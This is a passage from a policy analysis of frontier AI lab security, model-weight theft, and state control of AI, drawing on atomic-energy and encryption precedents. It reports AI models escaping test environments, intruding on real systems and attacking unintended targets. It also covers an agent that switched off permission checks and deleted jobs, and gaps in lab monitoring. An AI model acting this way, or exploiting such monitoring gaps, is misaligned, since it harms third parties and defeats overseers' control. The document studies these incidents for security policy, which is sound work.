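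An insider who wants to plant such a loyalty has to change the model without colleagues noticing, and one who wants a private copy without safeguards has to gain access to the weights. Logging who opens the weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive changes would obstruct both insiders, as well as a Chinese agent. Forethought therefore considers research into better information security and reliable ways to detect secret loyalties worthwhile regardless of how many AI projects there are.

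These defences work only if they bind the people at the top. State vetting screens for disloyalty to the state, so it is unlikely to catch a president or a minister who plans to misuse a model. The two-person rule gives little protection, and may protect a conspiracy, if the chief executive picks both people and can dismiss either. It can disperse power and stop a coup only if the second person is free to refuse and has somebody outside the building to tell.

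Close ties between labs and officials make that outside check harder to find. In Leicht's account, the government needs the frontier labs to keep its strategic edge and a rising stock market, and the labs will accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. AI Now stresses the favours companies receive, while Leicht stresses their obedience to the state, and both can be true. A regulator will hesitate to punish a company that it can't allow to fail, and companies that depend on the regulator's goodwill will be reluctant to refuse an improper request.

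A security standard doesn't have to create this relationship if the government inspects labs without running them, as it does with nuclear power stations. But some of what advocates want would bring labs and the government closer. Classified threat briefings are useful to a lab, and they also give its managers a reason to stay on good terms with whoever provides them.

### Would one project be safer than several?

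The most extreme form of concentration would be a single Western AGI project, which a government could create by merging the labs or by shutting down all but the leader. Security is one of the main reasons people give for it, but Forethought found it unclear whether a single project would be harder to steal from.

Merging the labs has some advantages. There would be fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. A merged project would have more money than any one lab, and its closeness to the government would give it access to the best official expertise. But its importance would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had together. And the government could provide or require much of the same security without merging the labs.

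Invented numbers show how much depends on these details. Suppose three labs each face a 20 per cent chance of theft this year and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses a model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A merged project with the same defences would face 20 per cent, a large improvement. But:

- If one foreign agency is behind all the attacks, and its skill decides whether they succeed, the three risks are not independent. In the extreme case it robs all three labs or none, the chance of losing a model is 20 per cent either way, and merging gains nothing.
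- If the merged project attracts so much more effort that its own risk rises to 50 per cent, it is slightly worse than three independent labs.
- If government help cuts the risk at each separate lab to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 14 per cent, which beats the merged project at 20. The merged project wins again if it gets the same help and attracts no extra attacks.

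A theft from the merged project could also cost more, because it would hold the methods of all three labs in one place.

Forethought thinks merging is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. A criminal gang can't easily increase its effort when a target becomes harder to steal from, whereas China has the resources to do so and would have a stronger motive. This supports merging if a government mainly wants to prevent misuse by anyone, but much less if it wants to stay ahead of China.

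The effects on competition are also mixed. One project would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Pooling the labs' chips could lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by speeding up. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no rival selling similar models, the project could keep its best ones for itself, and fewer outside experts could spot a secret loyalty in them. A government could require the project to license its models to competing companies and forbid it to lobby, but the project might be strong enough to ignore those rules. Access would depend less on such rules if there were several competing labs, because they would have to sell their models to survive.

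Forethought calls this conclusion very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that a single project would be more careful, could reasonably prefer the merger.

It also rejects the argument that a merger is coming anyway. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of labs, but two can survive as long as the market is worth more than twice what it costs to compete. If a leading model cost $100 billion to build and customers would pay $250 billion in total, two equal competitors could each take in $125 billion and make a profit.

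### Two precedents

The fullest US attempt to bring a technology under government control followed the Second World War. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the sole owner of every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and of the material itself. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making the material or turning it into weapons, and paid compensation.

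The rules on information went further. Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the act put nearly everything about atomic energy into a category called Restricted Data, which only people with a clearance could see. Such data was "born classified", meaning the law covered a new idea the moment somebody had it, without any official having to decide so. The rule applied to private researchers using their own money as well as to government staff.

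Congress's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. *Liminal 1946* (2013) recounts that in April the committee added the Restricted Data provision, along with a liaison committee that gave the armed forces an official role in the commission's work. A real theft had helped turn a limited proposal into a sweeping one, and Leicht expects AI policy to develop the same way.

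The secrecy had modest results. Physics World notes that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only three years after the act. Decades later, Howard Morland, a writer with no clearance, worked out how the hydrogen bomb functioned. The government went to court over his article, then dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* points out that the attempt to suppress his drawings may have given the secret away. Secrecy also caused problems inside the programme. Quist reports that the wartime practice of telling workers only what their jobs required caused a significant delay at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge.

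One secret does seem to have mattered. In 1940 American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The American physicists protected one fact for a short time, before their government showed any interest in controlling it. Their secrecy was much closer to a lab keeping a training method to itself than to the government controls of 1946.

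The American government tried to control encryption and failed. According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, it treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while the NSA, and later the FBI, sought authority over research and its spread. Around 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations examined public cryptography and atomic Restricted Data in the same report. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration proposed "key escrow", which would give citizens powerful encryption but leave the state a way to read their messages.

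The proposal failed, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warning about lost growth abroad decided the matter, though the true reason remains uncertain. New America's *With Encryption Once Again Under Threat* adds that by the end of the decade policymakers saw strong encryption as good for internet security, civil liberties and the economy. New rules followed on 14 January 2000, allowing companies to export retail products with encryption of any strength. The industry regarded the rules as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau (2000) in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*.

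Frontier AI has something in common with each.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None; an ordinary computer is enough | Advanced chips in large numbers |
| What a thief can copy | Designs, but not the material | The whole product | Weights and methods, but not the chips |
| Who owned it when controls began | Mostly the government | Mostly companies and individuals | Private companies |
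| Civilian market | Hardly any yet | Large and growing | Large and growing |
| Foreign suppliers | None | Several | Chinese labs, some with open-weight models |

Like making plutonium, training a frontier model takes a large, expensive site that a government can find and inspect. Leicht uses this similarity to argue that AI won't escape state control as encryption did. But methods and published weights are more like encryption software, which anyone can copy across a border in minutes. A government might therefore control the largest data centres but not what people do with last year's models. That could be the worst outcome for critics of concentration, because a few approved bodies would hold the newest AI while the restrictions did little to stop misuse of older models.

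The atomic precedent also bears on Leicht's claim, in the 2025 essay, that securitisation is irreversible. The American state gave up much of its ownership, and private companies now run the country's nuclear power stations, but it kept the Restricted Data category. If AI followed the same course, secrecy would be the main concern.

Encryption exporters fought the controls on their products. The leading AI labs may not fight as hard. Leicht singles out Anthropic as a company that takes security seriously and might be relieved to hand some responsibility to the government. He adds that the libertarians most opposed to nationalisation tend to dislike Anthropic. Firms that lose sales or freedom under the rules, such as chip makers and the backers of open-weight models, are more likely to resist.

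## How well the leading labs are protected

By its own account, Anthropic could not stop a determined state from stealing its models, so it has good reason to want the government's help with security. Few people now dispute that a lab would probably lose to such an attacker. The embarrassments that OpenAI and Anthropic have suffered since 2023 are harder to interpret. They fall into four kinds, with different causes and remedies, though commentators often treat them as a single record of carelessness.

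| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Main public cases at OpenAI and Anthropic | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Someone leaves with a copy of the model | None confirmed | Stronger defences around the machines that hold the weights |
| Unauthorised access | Someone uses a model without permission but gets no copy | Contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tighter control of logins, contractors and customers |
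| Leaked information | Code, methods or plans get out | OpenAI's internal forum, 2023; the source code of Claude Code, 2026 | Limits on who sees what; more careful publishing |
| Containment failure | A model acts outside the environment meant to confine it | An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face and three Anthropic incidents, all disclosed in July 2026 | Sturdier test environments, live monitoring, outside review |

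The fear that China will copy a frontier model is about stolen weights, and no such theft is publicly known. Keeping the weights on an isolated network would do little to prevent unauthorised access to a model that the lab offers to outside users. Leaks are a reason for more secrecy inside the labs, but containment failures are closer to a reason for less, because outsiders can help investigate them only if the lab shares the details.

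### Ratings from outside, admissions from inside

The Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below SL3 appeared on 4 December 2026. It relied on two unnamed people who knew about the assessments and quoted Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security and said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal, who adds that Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account. Nevertheless, Κυανούρας (2026) reports in *OpenAI και Anthropic* that Anthropic accepted the need to invest more against advanced state threats.

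Anthropic's objection is fair but incomplete. An assessor without inside access may miss good defences and rate the company too low, but may also miss weaknesses and rate it too high. Several of the weaknesses described below became public only because Anthropic wrote about them.

Anthropic's own documents offer a better check on the rating. The company grades its protections by "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. Its most capable models get ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, explains that ASL-3 aims to stop most attackers who are not states, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Three kinds of attacker are out of scope:

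- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- around ten non-state groups with state-level resources;
- "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines the last phrase as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so it covers an ordinary engineer with the right permissions as well as a trained mole. These are the employees best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders who abuse their own access. Anthropic's stated aim therefore falls a little short of SL3, regardless of what RAND could see, and "at or just below" looks about right.

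Anthropic has controls that would hinder such an employee. In February it listed ten notable ones, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several of them closely resemble RAND's recommendations for SL3. In the August edition of its report, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but blacked out the caveats and did not identify the six, according to a security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Publishing the caveats might help a thief, but without them an outsider can't tell whether, for instance, the limit on outgoing data covers every cluster of machines that holds a model.

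In August, Anthropic still excluded states and sophisticated insiders from the attackers it aims to stop, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It also gave three reasons to expect security to get harder. The company keeps adding computing power at suppliers whose security varies, giving attackers more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences, which makes determined attackers more capable. And as labs check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

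The most tempting target may be a model the public never sees. The August report described an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for customers. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). The main concern in the Cipher Brief article was unreleased models like this one.

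### Anthropic's efforts to catch up

In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running autonomous AI agents on a scale the old controls were not built for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. The company also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block any outgoing traffic that had not been specifically allowed.

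These changes are substantial, and they are evidence against the view that a lab will never slow down for security without a law. They also show how much remained to be done. Blocking outgoing traffic by default is a basic way to protect a large file, but in spring 2026 it was still on the list of improvements at a company that had been selling ASL-3 models for most of a year.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 July 2027 for the next round, in which the company hopes to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements. Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if both dates hold, it could have the kind of model Aschenbrenner most feared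 losing for several months without all the protection it had planned. Anthropic also warns that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This is the strongest support in the public record for the advocates' claim that security work has to start early.

Most of this detail is about Anthropic because it publishes long accounts of its own shortcomings. A lab that published nothing would have fewer known failures but might be no safer. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August revelations alarming but came away with a slightly better view of the company, partly because it had not been obliged to reveal them.

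### Did Anthropic break an earlier promise?

Some critics say Anthropic has failed to meet its own security standard. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, the company promised to protect ASL-3 models against corporate espionage teams. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that it was probably not keeping that promise. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Habryka thought a determined team inside one of those companies could probably extract the weights from that company's data centres, and that the policy did not exclude such a team from the attackers it covered. Anthropic's security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did elsewhere.

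The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can apply the same security controls in every data centre it rents and still be unable to keep out an owner who controls the hardware. But the cloud companies would risk an enormous business by stealing from a customer, and Habryka had no evidence that any of them had tried. The disagreement is about whether a promise to resist corporate spies covers the companies that own the hardware. If it does, Anthropic would have needed either hardware that its suppliers can't read or its own data centres.

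The policy has since become harder to break. Earlier versions combined general goals with lists of required controls. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped the lists as "overly rigid" and kept the goals, one of which is that models be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. This is partly reasonable, since a company can meet every requirement on an outdated list and still be vulnerable to theft. But outsiders can't easily check whether a lab would stop "most attackers", whereas they could check whether it had a particular control.

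When Anthropic introduced the new version, it said it had always expected some of the strongest measures, such as preventing misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company alone. It had hoped that governments would help by the time those measures became necessary. Advocates of national-security protection can cite this as evidence that voluntary commitments stop being enough just when the danger becomes serious. Critics of securitisation can reply that a company that finds its promises too expensive has an obvious interest in calling them the government's responsibility.

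### People who used a model without permission

In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic got a key that let them use several of its models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Once Anthropic found out, it contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says the contractors obtained no weights and saw no customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, apparently describing the same breach, adds that unauthorised users reached the model on the day Anthropic launched its restricted release.

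The response was fast, but the detection was slow. Two weeks is long enough to look for weaknesses in a good deal of software. It is also long enough to collect material for distillation. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for a successful distillation attack, and a script that asked one question every two minutes would pass that number in a fortnight. There is no indication that the contractors did anything of the kind. Still, a restricted release is only as restricted as the least careful supplier with a login, and a better RAND rating for the weights would not have changed that. (Officials' suspicions that Chinese users had also reached Mythos belong to the story of the June export-control order.)

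A less dramatic lapse affected far more people. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that hired them, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding transcripts from people hired to test the safeguards, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

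The contractors in this case were authorized to use the models, so this was a failure of safeguards, not of access control. It bears on the argument about misuse by criminals and terrorists, who could get access to an unfiltered model much more easily by being hired to use it than by stealing one. It is not evidence that foreign spies can break into the labs.

### Leaks and an ordinary break-in

In the oldest case on the list, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, this is only partly comforting, because researchers discuss training methods on internal messaging systems. Nobody outside the company can say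 how much valuable information the hacker read.

In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, a leak discussed in thezvi's *AI #162*. Claude Code passes a programmer's requests to the model and carries out the model's instructions. The leaked code contained no weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude, though competitors could study how Anthropic gets useful work out of its models. Preventing such accidents requires a more careful release process, and background checks on staff or an isolated network for the weights would have made no difference.

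In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI while hunting for bugs, with Claude as their main assistant. Getting into a company's systems is not the same as reaching its model weights. The RAND rating concerns only the weights, which a lab could guard well even if its website were insecure.

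RAND assumed that an SL3 attack would involve ten experienced people. It is more troubling that, if a commercial AI model can do some of their work, three people may be able to mount the same operation. A lab's security level could then fall even if its defences didn't change. One successful bug hunt doesn't establish that this has happened, and defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities first. But the bug hunt does suggest that a rating from 2024 or even early 2026 needs regular revision.

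### Models that got out

The containment failures of 2026 came from the models themselves, not from thieves. In July OpenAI disclosed that models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment. The episode ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

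Anthropic's models could reach the internet without escaping their test environment, because an outside firm had misconfigured it and left it connected, although Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection. According to thezvi, this happened in 141,006 test runs, three of which led to intrusions into real systems. Nobody noticed any of the intrusions until Anthropic went back over its records.

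A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a further case from a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given models internet access and turned off their usual safeguards. In ten of 122 runs, models took action against real targets that were not part of the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8 per cent rate is much higher than the rate in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, but the comparison is of little use because the tasks and conditions were so different.

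Anthropic later concluded that its models' actions were misaligned but narrow, since the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been set. In the institute's case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. The model still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the situation was real. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", largely because of these events.

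Both companies changed their procedures. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now has an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to seal their environments, check the seal before every test and watch the model throughout.

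OpenAI had a second incident about two months after disclosing the first. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Since then it has run frontier training without a live internet connection, used its strongest models to test the barriers continually, and built a central switch that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds. Everybody at the company already had reason to be careful after the first incident, so good intentions and a round of fixes were evidently not enough to prevent another.

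Anthropic says, correctly, that its internal security played no part in the July incidents, because they took place on another firm's machines. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about whether China could steal Claude. Vetting researchers for foreign ties, which some people cite the Hugging Face attack to justify, would address a different problem. The better remedies are sturdier test environments and an independent account of what happened, such as the one METR agreed to help provide.

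Containment bears on theft because the labs now let AI agents work on the same computers as their staff, and an agent with broad permissions resembles an insider who works very fast. Anthropic's August report described an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with the usual permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks it was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. The company can't be sure, because its monitoring did not cover any of the agents and it learned of the incident only from the damage. A spy who hijacked such an agent would have had the same freedom and would have avoided causing damage that could lead to discovery.

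Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. Its automatic checks covered some kinds of internal traffic completely and others hardly at all, according to ai.rud.is. The incidents behind the higher risk estimate all occurred in traffic of which the company sampled 0.2 per cent. If a model took 100 harmful actions in that traffic and the sampling was random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Anthropic has since extended its monitoring. It watches for stolen weights with other tools, including alerts for unusual transfers, so these figures don't measure its chance of noticing a theft, but they make it harder to assume that a lab would notice one.

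### What the lack of a confirmed theft proves

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier lab's weights, and that still appears to be true a year later. None of the incidents above is a confirmed case, and the Financial Times report covered only what a state could do. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted as leaks got out after their developers had shared them with other people, so those leaks were not break-ins at a lab.

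A year without a reported theft is reassuring only to the extent that the public would hear about one. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30 per cent chance that somebody had stolen a given model. If the public would learn of nine thefts in ten, there was a 3 per cent chance of an undiscovered theft and a 70 per cent chance of no theft. After a year with no report, the estimated chance of a theft therefore falls to 3 ÷ 73, or about 4 per cent. If the public would learn of only one theft in ten, the estimate falls only to 27 ÷ 97, or about 28 per cent.

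The first figure is more realistic for criminals and activists. They would want to sell the model, publish it or boast about it, and the Meta and Mistral leaks became public because copies spread. The long absence of similar news about the leading American models is therefore decent evidence that no such group has stolen one. An intelligence service would instead run the copy in secret and try to keep its access so it could take the next model too. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab would find nothing missing.

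Even if the lab noticed the theft, the public might not find out. The company might keep quiet to avoid worrying investors and customers, and a government that learned of the theft through its own spying might do the same to protect its source. OpenAI knew its forum had been breached, but the breach took more than a year to become public.

The silence also doesn't support Harris and Harris's view that Chinese agents are inside every American lab. Weak defences make a theft possible but don't by themselves make it likely, because the attacker must also want the model enough to risk being caught and losing other sources.

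An outside team could test a lab's security by trying to steal a dummy file as large as a model's weights, recording how far it got and how long the lab took to notice. We would learn more from this than from waiting for a real theft to be discovered. Anthropic allowed a similar test of the system that monitors its AI agents. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking that system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Nobody has published a comparable test of how well a frontier lab protects its weights.

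## What an adversary would gain from a stolen model

No theft of a model has been confirmed, so the closest evidence of what a thief could do comes from people who used the models with permission and from spies and criminals who used them through accounts. A foreign intelligence service can already use a good American model under a false name or download an open-weight one, so its gain from stealing a model's weights is only what they add to that access.

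### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

Much of the debate concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had combined several flaws into a single attack.

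The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported the clearest improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn noted that AISI could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. It put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had rated the two models as equals, partly because they were looking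 at results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

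The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models follow a long-standing trend, with no unexpected jump. For a thief, the disagreement is mostly about timing. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's exploit-writing skill by about November 2026 even without a jump.

### The tests on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. The Economist repeated the remark, and social-media users soon turned it into a story about an AI hacking the NSA.

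An unnamed official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*. He assumed that the result depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

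Two security specialists raised further objections in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria said all the evidence so far indicated that Mythos needs an expert's direction to find significant flaws.

These are good reasons to discount the headline, but they are less reassuring if a state steals the model. A major intelligence service already employs experts and has practice getting into closed networks. A small group with neither would face serious obstacles.

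More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government asking it to lift its June order restricting Mythos models, which they said were "quite good" at finding flaws and building attacks but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the danger, but if other models can do similar work, an adversary would gain less by stealing Mythos. The NSA declined to comment and has published no results, so Warner's account is weak evidence of how much damage an outsider with Mythos could do.

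### What changes when the thief has the weights

A hostile state can do a lot without stealing a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage and which used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products could no longer detect it. The group used Claude models that were available for anyone to buy, all less capable than Mythos.

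But the group was using them on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could examine the group's requests, cut it off, improve its own safeguards and warn the authorities. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

If the spies had the weights, Anthropic could not close their account or read logs of their activity. Some victims may learn of an attack only because the lab saw it being planned, and they would lose that warning. An intelligence service would also no longer have to reveal its targets to an American company by typing them into that company's product, and this secrecy may matter to it as much as the model's capabilities.

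The thief could also remove the safeguards. Anthropic said that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and reported that it had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, the more widely available version of the same model. The thief could then train the model on its own hacking records, or on the software its targets use, which could make the model better suited to the thief's purposes than anything the lab sells.

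Anyone can get the same privacy and freedom by downloading an open-weight model. Stealing a frontier model also gives the thief its greater capability, which remains an advantage until an open model matches it.

### Chips, engineers and data

A thief needs the right hardware to use the weights. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, who says frontier models run on specialised equipment that is "functionally" a supercomputer and essentially exists only in data centres. Tait was arguing that a model could not escape and survive on ordinary computers, but the same limit applies to a thief who has nothing else.

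How much equipment the thief needs depends on what it wants to do. Suppose that

- the weights fill 1 terabyte, as in the earlier example;
- each AI chip has 100 gigabytes of memory;
- 16 chips can hold the model with room to work, and together run 50 AI agents at once.

A team that wants to run 50 agents needs 16 chips, which would fit in two ordinary AI servers. A large hacking campaign with 1,000 agents would need 320 chips. An attempt to automate AI research with 100,000 agents would need 32,000 chips, plus more to run the experiments those agents design. A model ten times as large would need about ten times as many chips. A version cut to 4 bits per number would need about a quarter as many as the original.

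On these assumptions, a shortage of chips would hardly hinder Chinese spies who wanted to use a stolen model for hacking, but it could seriously limit a Chinese lab that wanted to use one for research. A criminal gang might manage with a few rented servers if it could hide what it was running on them.

An intelligence service could also afford to run a stolen model. According to Epoch AI, AISI allowed models 100 million tokens per attempt at some of its attack simulations. At RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, one attempt would cost $500. Even if a newer, larger model cost ten times as much to run, the service could afford thousands of attempts.

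The thief also needs engineers who can get an unfamiliar model running across many chips. If they have the weights but not the lab's code, they must first work out how the weights fit together. Retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests takes comparatively little data, but building a better successor takes a great deal, along with know-how that the weights don't contain. A leading Chinese lab has such engineers and much of the data, while most terrorist groups have neither.

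### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears N months after the lab releases its own. A thief who copies the lab's model on release day can be ahead of everyone who relies on open models for at most N months. Any delay in stealing the model or getting it to work shortens the lead. If the thief takes the model before its release, the lead is longer by the time that remained until release:

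**useful lead = N + months stolen before release − months stolen after release − months to get it working**

Current estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary by a factor of two or more. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* (2026) cites assessments that open Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and a broader estimate from Epoch AI of about seven months.

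| Assumption | N | When the thief gets the model | Months to get it working | Useful lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lag | 3 | At release | 1 | 2 months |
| Short lag, late theft | 3 | 3 months after release | 1 | None |
| Epoch AI's lag | 7 | At release | 1 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's lag, early theft | 7 | 4 months before release | 1 | 10 months |
| A jump like Mythos Preview's | 14 | At release | 1 | 13 months |

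The last row adds the usual seven-month lag to the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend in writing exploits. The sum is rough because Epoch AI's two estimates measure different things. The intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected a faster spread. In June 2026 its agencies predicted that such hacking ability would be broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. That would be about eight months after Mythos Preview if they meant by the end of 2026, or up to 14 months if they meant within twelve months of the prediction.

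China would gain less than the table suggests if its labs have unreleased models that are better than their open ones. It would gain more if open models that match a stolen one in tests turn out to be worse at real work, which is quite possible.

The Cipher Brief's later article argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless to armed forces, because they take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Hackers can use a new model much sooner. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, only hours passed between the first access to a software company and the bulk theft of its data. The lead may end after six months, but the adversary would keep any data it copied during that time and may also keep hidden access to the systems it broke into.

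Defenders, for their part, gain time when nobody steals the model. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that America and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from the month before, also described a limited window before attacks become far more widespread. Keeping a thief out for seven months mostly postpones the damage unless hospitals and water companies repair their software in that time.

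### If the model speeds up the thief's own research

The thief's advantage is no longer limited to N months if they use the stolen model to build better ones, because any progress made this way lasts after the stolen model is out of date. The Cipher Brief warned about this use in its earlier article on unreleased models.

Suppose a thief uses the stolen model for six months, and its research goes *f* times as fast as it would with the thief's own best tools. The thief does 6 × *f* months of work in that time, a gain of 6 × (*f* − 1) months. The value of *f* depends largely on chips, because researchers spend part of their time thinking and programming and the rest waiting for experiments to run. Suppose the model makes the thinking and programming four times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting.

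| Share of research time spent waiting for experiments | Time the same work now takes | Speed-up (*f*) | Gain from six months' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 50% | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Half | 62.5% | 1.6 | 3.6 months |
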